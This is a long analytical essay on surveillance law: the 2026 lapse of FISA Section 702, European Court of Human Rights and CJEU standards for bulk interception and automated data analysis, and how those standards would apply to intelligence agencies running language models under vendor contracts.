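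Members were voting without a full public account of how the law worked. The surveillance court's March 17 opinion was still classified. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes how Senators Cotton and Warner asked the government to release it within 15 days, in time for the debate. It does not seem to have been public by June 22, when the Congressional Research Service wrote about the law's repeal.

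Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and most Democrats withdrew their support. On June 11 the House defeated another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day, for the first time since 2008.

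The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed, because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets existing orders outlast the statute. Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that roughly 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702, but Roll Call found little urgency in Congress a month later. Goitein told Michigan Public that companies still have to comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Nobody has tested that claim in court since the lapse, though the surveillance court reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about the temporary statute that Yahoo had challenged.

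The orders run until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, and a court of 11 judges could hardly issue orders for about 350,000 targets. Before the lapse, Cotton and another committee chairman, Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could expand collection overseas, but inside the United States it would conflict with the 1978 Act, which is still in force and still exclusive.

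By late November, supporters of Section 702 were trying to renew it before Democrats take control of both houses in January. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waits (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

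An expiry date gives Congress leverage, since without one the FBI's searches would probably have received much less attention. But the executive can weaken that leverage by getting a year's approval shortly before the deadline, as the ACLU accused the Biden administration of doing through a "secret court" in 2024. Expiry can also remove protections. When Section 702 lapsed, so did the neighbouring sections that required a court order to target an American abroad. Once current orders run out, those Americans will depend mainly on the attorney general's approval under an executive order. Congress could avoid this by making the limits permanent and letting only the power expire.

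### Late discovery and weak remedies

A limit is of little use if nobody outside the agency learns that officials have broken it.

| Practice | Law or ruling against it | How long until the public knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Communications Act of 1934, probably | 30 years | Newspapers and a Senate inquiry |
| Warrantless interception | 1978 Act | 4 years | Newspaper |
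| Bulk phone records under Section 215 | The section itself, as a court later read it | 7 years | Leak |
| Improper FBI searches | Court-approved rules | About 2½ years for one early case | A court opinion that the government published |

In March 2017, the FBI searched surveillance data for information on more than 70,000 people with access to its buildings and systems. The surveillance court criticised this in 2018, and the government published the opinion in October 2019. This single case suggests that compulsory reporting to a court reveals abuses sooner than waiting for a leak.

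Victims of surveillance have seldom won much, even after it was discovered. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. An Islamic charity called Al-Haramain had better evidence because officials had accidentally given it a classified document about its surveillance. A judge ruled in 2010 that the government had violated FISA and awarded two of the charity's lawyers about $20,000 each. An appeals court overturned the awards in 2012 because that part of the Act let victims sue a "person" but did not clearly let them sue the government. Nobody went to prison for the warrantless programme.

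Company and executive limits are at least as easy to reinterpret in secret as statutes are, and outsiders can rarely enforce them, so these statutory failures are not a reason to prefer them. The telegraph companies gave in despite their lawyers' advice, and the executive's limits held best when a court or Congress was watching. A statute added a standard that someone else could apply after the facts came out. In 1973 Richardson could say only that the watch lists were of questionable legality, whereas in 2015 judges held the bulk collection of phone records unlawful under the statute's wording, and Congress replaced that wording within a month.

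## What the European Court of Human Rights requires of surveillance law

The Section 215 case showed that a statutory limit can be too vague to restrain anyone. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has spent almost fifty years working out what a surveillance law must contain. It hears complaints against the 46 states that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty separate from the European Union. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so the Court's rulings do not bind the Pentagon. But they provide a published test of whether the rules on secret surveillance are good enough, and American law has no such test.

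### Article 8 and its three steps

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, family life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only if the interference passes three steps:

1. It is in accordance with the law. National law must permit it, and people must be able to find that law and understand roughly when it applies.
2. It serves a legitimate aim on the Convention's list, such as national security, public safety or preventing crime.
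3. It is necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers a real need and is proportionate to it.

Surveillance cases at the European Court of Human Rights are rarely decided on the government's aim, because almost any government can cite terrorism or espionage. When a government defends a secret surveillance law, the Court considers the other two tests, lawfulness and necessity, together. Under *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), such a law must be public and foreseeable and must contain effective safeguards against abuse, a requirement the Court calls "quality of law". Ordinary people must be able to learn when and on what conditions the authorities may listen, though a suspect need not be able to predict a particular wiretap.

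Under an "any lawful use" clause, a Pentagon lawyer can approve a search of purchased location records if no law forbids it. A European government, by contrast, needs a law that permits the search and has to defend that law's wording. This requirement also covers data an agency already holds, because the Court treats even storing information about someone's private life as an interference with the right to private life.

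### From *Klass* to *Zakharov*

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities secretly open letters and listen to telephone calls. They could not show that anyone had spied on them, but the Court heard the case because secret surveillance might otherwise escape review altogether. The American Supreme Court took a much stricter view of who could sue when it dismissed the challenge to Section 702 in 2013. The German lawyers lost because the law set strict conditions and independent bodies checked the minister's orders. But the European Court added that it was desirable in principle for a judge to supervise such powers.

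*Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984) is the closest European parallel to American purchases of data. James Malone, an antiques dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned that the police had tapped his telephone. No statute gave them that power, but an English judge had ruled in 1979 that tapping was lawful because nothing made it unlawful. The European Court held that the absence of a prohibition was not enough, because the law did not define with reasonable clarity how much discretion officials had or how they should use it. Parliament passed Britain's first interception statute the following year.

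*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) concerned a programme that searched international calls for catchwords. The Court rejected the complaint, but it applied a list of six things that an interception law must set out:

- the offences that can justify interception
- the categories of people whose communications officials may intercept
- a time limit
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material
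- precautions for sharing it
- the circumstances in which officials must delete it.

In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) the Court confirmed that the six safeguards also apply to national security cases, and it also examined supervision, notification and remedies. Russian law made mobile phone companies install equipment that let the security services listen directly. Officers needed a judge's order but did not have to show it to the company, so nobody outside the services would notice if they listened without one. The Court regarded showing the order as an important safeguard. An AI developer whose model runs on a classified network is in much the same position as the Russian phone companies.

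### Rules that nobody outside could read

*Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008, shows that having a statute is not enough to meet the Court's requirements. According to Statewatch's *Europe* (2008), three civil liberties groups alleged that the Ministry of Defence had built a facility at Capenhurst, in north-west England, to intercept 10,000 telephone channels at once between Dublin, London and the continent. Britain's 1985 Act let a minister issue a warrant for communications entering or leaving the country, along with a certificate describing what officials could examine. To prevent misuse, the Act required the minister to make "such arrangements as he considers necessary".

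The government kept these arrangements secret, and the groups objected that nobody could check whether officials followed them. A tribunal heard complaints but had no power over the arrangements, and a commissioner could review whether they were adequate in general but not whether officials had followed them in a particular case. The government replied that publishing them would reveal its interception methods, according to The Irish Times' *Liberty and Other organisations -v- the United Kingdom*.

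The Court ruled for the groups because Britain had told the public nothing about how officials chose material to examine, or how they shared, stored and destroyed it, according to a passage quoted in ICCL's *Calls for surveillance law reform after Strasbourg court victory*. The need for secrecy was a weak justification, since Germany had put comparable rules in a public statute and Britain itself had since published a code of practice under a newer law. That code helped Britain win a case about domestic wiretaps two years later, according to the Court's factsheet *Mass surveillance*.

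The ruling requires a state to publish the procedure that officials must follow, but not its targets or technical methods. Rules in the classified annex to President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, or in the blacked-out pages of OpenAI's contract, would therefore do little to help the government meet this standard, however strict they were.

### The stages of bulk interception

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, sixteen campaign groups, journalists and other applicants complained about GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, which was copying large flows of internet traffic from cables. Their case, *Big Brother Watch*, reached the Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the Court's most important cases. The judges divided bulk interception into four stages:

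1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a time.
2. Computers apply search terms, which the Court calls selectors. A "strong selector", such as an email address, identifies a particular person.
3. Analysts examine what the search terms have picked out.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them with others.

The British government argued that surveillance meaningfully interfered with privacy only when officials selected communications for examination. James Clapper similarly claimed that collection means taking a book off the library shelf. The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the interference grows as the process continues. It also called for stronger safeguards where computers process personal data automatically. A government would therefore find it hard to argue that a language model reading a million messages interferes with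 no one's privacy until an analyst opens a file.

Because the interference grows, the Court requires "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation before it starts. That body must know the purpose, the cables or routes involved, and at least the categories of search terms. Before an analyst uses a strong selector, someone else in the agency must check the reasons. An independent authority must supervise the whole process. Anyone who suspects that their communications were intercepted must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop intercepting and delete the material.

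Some of the six *Weber* safeguards were hard to apply because a law cannot easily name the offences or the categories of people when the purpose is to discover unknown threats. The Court considered reasonable suspicion less relevant for the same reason. It replaced the six safeguards with eight criteria, each of which national law must define clearly. On the same day in May 2021, it applied them to Sweden in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a case brought by a Stockholm foundation that litigates rights cases.

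| What the law must define | Britain, under its 2000 Act | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising bulk interception | Acceptable: broad, so other safeguards must compensate | Acceptable: eight listed purposes |
| When officials may intercept someone's communications | Acceptable: cables likely to carry useful foreign traffic | Acceptable: only traffic crossing the border |
| Procedure for authorisation | Defective: a minister decided, without seeing the categories of search terms | Acceptable: a special court decided in advance |
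| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Defective: strong selectors needed no prior internal approval | Acceptable, though only internal instructions required detailed logs |
| Precautions for sharing | Acceptable | Defective: no duty to weigh privacy before sending material abroad |
| Time limits, storage and deletion | Acceptable, though the law should have stated the shorter periods used in practice | Defective: no clear rule on deleting material without personal data |
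| Independent supervision | Acceptable: a commissioner who had been a senior judge | Acceptable: an inspectorate |
| Independent review afterwards | Acceptable: a tribunal open to anyone who suspected interception | Defective: the inspectorate reviewed complaints about work it supervised, and gave no reasons |

The Court weighs all eight criteria together, so strong safeguards in one area can make up for weak ones in another. Britain had some strong safeguards. In 2016 the commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year, and the tribunal could cancel a warrant and award compensation. But the judges unanimously held that these checks could not make up for three defects: no independent body authorised the warrants, applications did not include categories of search terms, and selectors linked to an individual did not need prior approval.

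Sweden did better at the start of the process. Its intelligence agency needed a permit from the Foreign Intelligence Court, where a lawyer or judge representing the public's interest in privacy normally attended. Permits lasted six months at most. Sweden's defects came later, in the rules on sharing and deleting material and in how the inspectorate reviewed complaints. The Court also called it "undoubtedly a shortcoming" that only internal instructions required the agency to log each step. It did not treat this as decisive, because independent overseers would probably notice if the agency stopped keeping logs. The Court may therefore give some weight to an internal rule if someone outside the agency checks that it is followed.

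### The judges who wanted a stricter test

In an opinion annexed to *Big Brother Watch*, Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but thought the test too weak. They objected that its eight criteria specify what a state must define but set few minimum standards for the definition. They wanted "thick red lines that may not be crossed" instead of an overall assessment, and argued that if a safeguard is a minimum, its absence should decide the case.

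The judges who wanted stricter safeguards than the majority had their best argument on searches for a named person. Bulk interception used this way works much like an ordinary wiretap, so they wanted a judge to approve the search and the agency to show something close to reasonable suspicion. The majority required only internal approval, but a colleague of the analyst may find it hard to refuse. The British and Dutch governments replied that having to justify search terms in the authorisation would seriously restrict bulk interception. That is a fair objection to listing thousands of technical search terms in advance, but a weaker one to explaining why the agency wants to read a particular person's messages.

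Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further and wrote that the Court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He thought the majority had trusted British oversight too readily. In 2016, ministers issued 3,007 interception warrants of all kinds and refused five requests. The commissioner had also failed to discover that British agencies had unlawfully handled the communications of Amnesty International and a South African legal charity. He also dissented when the Court upheld, by 12 votes to 5, the rules on receiving intelligence from abroad. He observed that GCHQ needs independent authorisation to intercept a Londoner's message on a cable to America, but not to receive the same message from the NSA if the NSA copies it at the other end.

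The majority held that each state may choose whether to use bulk interception. Hostile networks operate across borders and hide their communications, and Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, who had seen secret evidence, found no adequate alternative. In the Swedish case, the European Court of Human Rights noted that at least seven European states officially ran such programmes. The Court would therefore scrutinise a state's controls on bulk interception more strictly than its decision to use it.

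Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) sides with critics who saw the rulings as a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". That seems to describe their effect correctly, since a state can now lawfully run bulk interception if it builds the right procedures. Pinto de Albuquerque's objection that usefulness is not the same as necessity is also hard to answer. But judges who cannot see the secret evidence are badly placed to decide whether a programme is worth having. The Court left that choice to elected governments and legislatures and concentrated on whether they had written proper rules, which judges can assess in public.

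### When a judge has little to check

In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), a challenge by five Poles to their country's surveillance laws, the European Court of Human Rights found three violations of Article 8. Polish agencies already needed a court's approval for wiretaps, so they had the independent authorisation that Britain lacked. But the law did not require judges to confirm reasonable suspicion (Notes from Poland, *Polish surveillance law violates human rights, rules European court*, 2024).

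According to Klicki and Obem (2024), of the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, judges approve as many as 99% of requests for wiretaps, while access to phone records and location data has no outside oversight. Klicki was one of the applicants. As with America's surveillance court, a high approval rate doesn't prove that judges are careless, because agencies may bring only strong cases or revise weak ones. But a judge who isn't required to look for suspicion has little reason to refuse a request, so the law needs to specify what the independent body must check.

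The European Court of Human Rights has more recently extended the test beyond interception. In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), the Court applied it by analogy to undercover agents inside private organisations. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), the Court applied it to secret integrity tests and found that people who wanted to complain about an integrity test lacked effective access to an independent body.

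The European Court of Human Rights' *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) matters most for AI analysis because it concerned how an intelligence agency processes data, not only how it collects it. In 2021 Krassimir Kanev, who chairs a human rights group, asked Bulgaria's security agency whether it had gathered intelligence on him or his organisation. The agency refused to say. The Court found a violation by five votes to two because Bulgarian law gave people no effective protection against arbitrary processing, according to The Sofia Globe's *No effective safeguards in processing of data by Bulgaria's intelligence services*. American surveillance law is weakest in its protection against such processing.

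States win some of these cases. In 2025 the Grand Chamber accepted that Dutch authorities could lawfully pass phone-tap data from criminal investigations to the competition authority (ACA-Europe, *Flash News*, 2025). An agency may therefore reuse data for a new purpose if the law provides for it and offers adequate safeguards. The Court has addressed algorithms and face recognition in separate cases.

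### A contract, an order and a statute under the eight criteria

Suppose an American agency wants to run a language model over a large collection of foreign messages. Three instruments could limit what it does: OpenAI's Pentagon contract, as amended in March 2026; President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022; and Section 702, as amended in 2024 and in force until it lapsed in June. Each is among the stronger American examples of its kind. The grades are rough estimates of how each instrument would fare on its own.

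| Criterion | OpenAI's contract | Executive Order 14086 | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Fails: allows all lawful purposes, with exceptions | Partly passes: lists objectives, but the president may add some in secret | Passes: broad, but the statute defines foreign intelligence |
| Whose communications | Fails: protects U.S. persons from deliberate surveillance and leaves everyone else to the law | Partly passes: still allows bulk collection abroad | Passes: foreigners believed to be abroad |
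| Authorisation | Fails: no procedure | Fails: no independent body approves bulk collection first | Passes: a court approves the categories and rules each year |
| Selecting, examining and using | Fails: bans some uses but sets no procedure | Partly passes: principles, with details left to agencies | Partly passes: strict rules for FBI searches for Americans, unclear for a model that reads everything |
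| Sharing | Fails: no published rule | Passes on paper: officials must consider possible harm before sending data abroad | Partly passes: court-approved rules |
| Time limits and deletion | Fails: no published rule | Partly passes: retention rules, but no expiry date for collection | Passes: yearly approval and court-approved deletion rules |
| Independent supervision | Fails: the supplier monitors its own customer | Fails in practice: the president can remove the main overseers | Partly passes: a court reviews violations but relies on the government to report them |
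| Review afterwards | Fails: the people affected are not parties to the contract | Partly passes: a review court inside the Justice Department, for people from approved countries | Mostly fails: few people can prove interception |

The contract would fail before the Court reached the first criterion, because an interference needs a basis in national law. A government could not supply that basis by pointing to its supplier's terms or to Anthropic's two prohibitions. This is hardly a fault in the companies' drafting, since a usage policy can stop a supplier from helping with surveillance but was never meant to authorise it. The policy would still be useful as an extra barrier.

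The order comes closer, because Strasbourg judges take published executive rules into account, as they did with the British code of practice. But a statute provided for that code, both Houses of Parliament approved it, and courts had to consider it. An order that one person can rewrite, partly in secret, looks more like the arrangements in *Liberty*. The order's most serious failure is that it cannot provide independent authorisation. A president could promise to ask a court first, but only Congress can give a federal court the power to decide.

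Section 702 comes closest to meeting the Court's requirements. However, the Court might not classify it as bulk interception, because the NSA chooses its targets before it collects their messages. In that case, the Court might require more, including some evidence of suspicion about each target. Section 702 does well partly because of the particular procedures that Congress added. Britain's 1985 Act was also a statute, but it failed because it left the important rules to a minister.

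All three instruments are hard to apply to a model that needs no search terms. An official could ask it to read the whole collection and list anyone who seems hostile to the government. No analyst would have typed in a name or an email address, so a rule about strong selectors might not apply until the list existed. A legislator could close this gap by treating the instruction to the model as a search that needs approval and requiring separate approval before anyone opens a file on a person the model has named.

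### What Britain changed, and what other states ignored

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 added the independent authorisation that Britain's older law lacked. A minister still decides whether to issue a bulk interception warrant, but it takes effect only if a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, approves the decision. This "double lock" keeps a politician answerable to Parliament for the decision while letting someone outside the government block it. It also addresses part of the American argument for executive control, because a minister who approves a failed operation cannot blame the judge for ordering it.

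Parliament made this change in the 2016 Act, before the Grand Chamber condemned the law that the Act replaced, as Voorhoof noted in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). Snowden's leaks, critical reports at home and the litigation had all put pressure on the government. In *Liberty*, the Court likewise condemned the 1985 Act eight years after Parliament had replaced it. The Court cannot stop a bad programme quickly, but the prospect of losing there seems to affect what governments write into the next statute.

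It is less clear that the 2016 Act cured the other two defects. Its warrants must state the operational purposes for which officials may examine material, which is not quite the same as naming categories of search terms. In 2024 Parliament also loosened the Act by creating a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as collections of already public material. Once a judicial commissioner has approved a category, an agency can approve individual datasets within it without a minister's approval. Agencies would want to use AI models to analyse datasets of this sort.

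The Court cannot repeal a law. A committee of member governments supervises compliance, mostly through diplomatic pressure. Bulgaria lost a case over its surveillance law in 2007, and in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022) the Court again found inadequate safeguards. Bulgaria's surveillance supervisors still lacked independence and powers, according to a summary in Novinite, and repeated scandals suggested real abuses. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog about the Court, reports that Bulgaria still struggles to comply and that officials there often use covert surveillance to intimidate people or gather blackmail material. Russia never carried out the *Zakharov* ruling, and the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, expelled it in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine.

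Parliament could repeal the British double lock by an ordinary majority, though the debate would be public and the government would probably lose the next case in Strasbourg. A government that no longer cared about losing could withdraw from the Convention on six months' notice. The Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to withdraw if it returned to power.

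## What European courts have ruled on automated analysis

The Strasbourg interception cases are mostly about how agencies gather messages. Since 2020, European judges have also ruled on what a computer may do with data that somebody already holds, in cases involving telephone records, flight bookings, police files, welfare records and camera images. None of these cases involved a large language model, but the judges had to decide whether analysing data needs its own legal permission, a question that American surveillance law mostly leaves open.

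### Screening a whole country's connection data

In 2015 France gave its intelligence services a power that critics call the "black box". Telecoms companies check all their customers' traffic and location data for signs of a terrorist threat, using parameters that the authorities set. The software does not name anyone, but the authorities can ask who is behind a match. Campaign groups challenged the power in the French courts, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg how EU law applied. National courts in the EU must follow the rulings of the CJEU, which is separate from the Strasbourg court.

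In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2020), the CJEU held that the screening interfered with people's rights "regardless of how that data is used subsequently". The interference was particularly serious because the software checked everyone, including people without even a remote link to terrorism. Anonymity in the first pass did not prevent the interference, because the authorities could later identify the person behind any match. The American immigration agency's argument that advertising IDs make location data anonymous would probably fail at the CJEU for the same reason.

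The judges allowed the screening only while the country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is either present or foreseeable. They also required a law that itself defines how far the interference may go. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the decision to screen, and a person must check each match before the authorities act against anyone.

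### Air passengers and false matches

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send their booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit compares passengers with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns of booking and travel that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime. Belgium's law extended the system to flights within the EU and to other kinds of transport. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged that law.

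In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but read it very narrowly. It held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. It also objected that nobody may be able to explain why such a system picked out a particular passenger, in which case the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, describes further limits the judges read into the text, including a general six-month retention period and a requirement of reasonable suspicion for later use.

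According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), five out of six people whom the software flagged were false matches. As with the model that reads a million dossiers, even accurate software will produce mostly false matches when real targets are very rare.

The CJEU relied on human review to catch false matches but, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, did not say how many would be too many. A fixed number would be hard to defend, since a false match that an officer dismisses in a minute does much less harm than one that leads to questioning at the border. But an officer who sees mostly false matches may start to dismiss correct ones too.

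### A sliding scale for police databases

The police in the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state legislature passed a law for it the following year. The platform automatically drew on three police databases, one of which also held details of people who had reported crimes, witnesses, and people involved in traffic accidents. It had 2,099 users, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those cases, they used it to prevent expected crimes, without having to show a specific danger. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law but never used it.

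Hesse had a good reason for wanting the software, because when police records sit in separate systems, police can miss that they concern the same people. Hesse cited the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people between 2000 and 2007 while the police failed to connect the crimes. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the aim was legitimate and that no less intrusive method would work as well, but it still ruled against both laws.

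German law already restricted the reuse of police data for new purposes. The judges observed that this rule dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, so their working hours limited what they could learn. The software is meant to remove that limit. It can also produce a profile of a person's movements and relationships that no officer could have assembled by hand. The court therefore held that automated analysis can be a separate interference, beyond the original collection and reuse of the data, and that it needs its own justification. Amodei makes a similar argument, that surveillance law has not kept up with cheap analysis, but American courts have not turned it into a general rule.

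How much justification the law must demand depends on how much analysis it permits:

| What the statute permits | What it must require |
|---|---|
| Almost any data and any method, including profiles and machine assessments of how dangerous someone is | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state |
| Less intrusive analysis, because the statute restricts both data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
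| Only insights that officers could realistically have reached by hand, more slowly | Possibly no more than the ordinary rules on reusing data |

A danger is identifiable when specific facts point to a type of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people. General experience is not enough. The Hesse and Hamburg laws belonged in the top row because they imposed almost no restrictions, yet they let the police analyse data before any such danger existed.

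Both states replied that their police did not use the full power and that the technology could not yet do everything the wording allowed. The court rejected this defence and judged the laws by what they permitted. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to keep out self-learning algorithms, but the judges found that the new word excluded nothing. If legislators want the police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must expressly rule out self-learning systems. Officials may settle the technical details, but only under a statute that requires them to document and publish their rules.

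The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, but only if officers suspected a particularly serious crime and expected similar ones, explained each search in writing, and left out data from wiretaps and other intrusive methods.

### Welfare records and faces

Three other rulings concern systems that score people or recognise them. The Dutch system SyRI combined government records on work, taxes, benefits, housing, debts and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A statute authorised SyRI and listed the categories of data it could use, but in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the statute violated Article 8 of the European Convention. The government had kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to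 it, and it did not have to tell people when SyRI flagged them. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but neither they nor the public could check how this system worked. The government did not appeal.

South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with watch lists. No statute dealt specifically with the technology, so the force relied on its general powers, data protection law, a government code and its own policies. Ed Bridges, whose face the cameras had probably scanned in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest, took the force to court. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to set up the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased. But the court thought the scanning itself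 was proportionate, partly because the system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. The force later resumed scanning under a stricter, clearer policy that met the objection to officers' discretion.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that a democratic society does not need technology as intrusive as face recognition to pursue a peaceful protester for a minor offence. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police apparently used face recognition to identify him from pictures online, and then used cameras in the metro to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of his one-man demonstration. The European judges doubted that Russian law met their quality of law test, but they based their ruling mainly on necessity, so clearer rules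 would not have been enough to justify what the police did.

### Whether analysis is a separate interference

The CJEU and German rulings most clearly support the principle that analysis needs its own legal basis, because the data already existed and the judges had to decide what the analysis added. The SyRI ruling also supports it, since the court rejected a law that listed the data in detail because the law included too little about the method. The face recognition cases support it less strongly because cameras were also collecting new data.

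If a computer checks a million records in a few seconds and shows an officer three, the other 999,997 people have still been checked, and a slight change in the search could put any of them on the officer's screen. The police choose the search, so they also decide how safe everyone else is from being flagged. The German court said that quick checks are less serious when they have no consequences for people who do not match, which partly accepts the reasonable objection that these people lose nothing. It still makes sense to regulate the power to search, and to adjust the rules to how much the search can reveal, as the German court did.

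Some German lawyers would apply the principle even earlier. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging police databases into a permanent pool is a serious interference even before anyone analyses the data, because the pool includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. He considers the current laws unconstitutional on that ground alone, because they set no retention periods and no threshold for what goes in.

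### A model whose uses no statute lists

Gotham at least has a recognisable purpose. A general-purpose language model can do almost anything with text, and no legislature could list all its uses. Suppose a German police force lets one read all its case files under a law that simply allows "automated processing", and officers give it three instructions:

- summarise this witness statement
- find every connection between these two suspects
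- list the people in these files who might attack someone.

An officer could do the summary by hand, so the ordinary rules on reusing data would probably be enough for it. The search for connections begins with known people, though it could still draw in many bystanders. The last instruction has the machine search openly and assess how dangerous people are, which the court considered especially intrusive. Because judges look at what a law permits, a law allowing all three uses would have to meet the standard for the last one. The force could not save the law by promising to use the model only for summaries. Legislators would have to write that restriction into the statute or require an identifiable danger for every use.

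A European supplier could still sign an "any lawful use" clause, but the agency could carry out the more intrusive kinds of analysis only if a statute permitted them.

The objections to self-learning systems apply less clearly to language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed between versions, so a supplier could argue that the model does not rewrite its own criteria and that people test each new version. That would answer part of the CJEU's reasoning, but it would not help much if the model were told to find suspicious passengers, because nobody would have set the criteria beforehand. The model can write a plausible explanation for each name, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer, so the passenger would have the same difficulty challenging the result. The German court also warned that even rigidly programmed systems can be too complex to check, which suggests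 that whether anyone can test the result will matter more than whether the system counts as "self-learning".

A legislature can regulate such a model without foreseeing every instruction users might give it. The legislature can decide which databases the model may read, whether a search must start from a known fact, and whether the answer may rank or assess people, and the same rules would apply to next year's model.

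### What the AI Act and the AI convention leave out

Police analysis tools regularly count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act of 2024, according to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026). Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, suppliers and police forces will have to document, test and supervise these tools. But the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments did not want the Act to change that.

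The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion less than it appears to. If a developer sells the same model to banks and to an intelligence service, the developer must still meet the Act's requirements for the product, but the service's own use remains outside the Act. If the service then lends the model to ordinary police investigators, the Act applies to their use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, concludes that a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did.

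The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy has a similar gap. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its first signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights.

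The European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security, so a government that cites national security must still defend its law before the European Court of Human Rights. A state can suspend some of its obligations in a war or public emergency, but it has to notify the Council of Europe and give reasons.

EU law can also apply to intelligence work when a government makes private companies process the data, which is why the CJEU could rule on the French black boxes. When an agency analyses data on its own computers, without imposing duties on telecoms companies, the limits come mainly from national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. This would usually be the case for a frontier model on a classified network. European protection is therefore weakest for the most secret uses, although the Convention still applies.

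Germany shows how large the gap can be. Three months after the constitutional ruling, the country's data protection authorities issued a resolution, DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), which addressed its requirements to the intelligence services as well as the police. But interface, a Berlin think tank, found that those services had expanded automated analysis for more than ten years without specific statutory rules or much public debate.

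### How governments responded

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) traces the many new laws that German federal and state legislatures passed in response to the 2023 ruling. In almost three dozen earlier rulings on how security agencies handle information, the constitutional court had likewise called for changes to the law instead of forbidding a method. Legislators have therefore learned that they can usually keep a power if they rewrite the conditions for using it.

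The new conditions may still be too loose. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) cannot see why legislators make so little use of the methods the court offered for reducing the intrusion, above all restricting which databases the software may read. Hesse amended its law in 2023, but the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the constitutional court in 2026 that the new rules left the choice of method about as open as one could imagine. It also said they seemed tailored to the present supplier, which treats the system's inner workings as trade secrets. Such secrecy also weakens parliament. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that legislators cannot hold ministers to account for software they know too little about.

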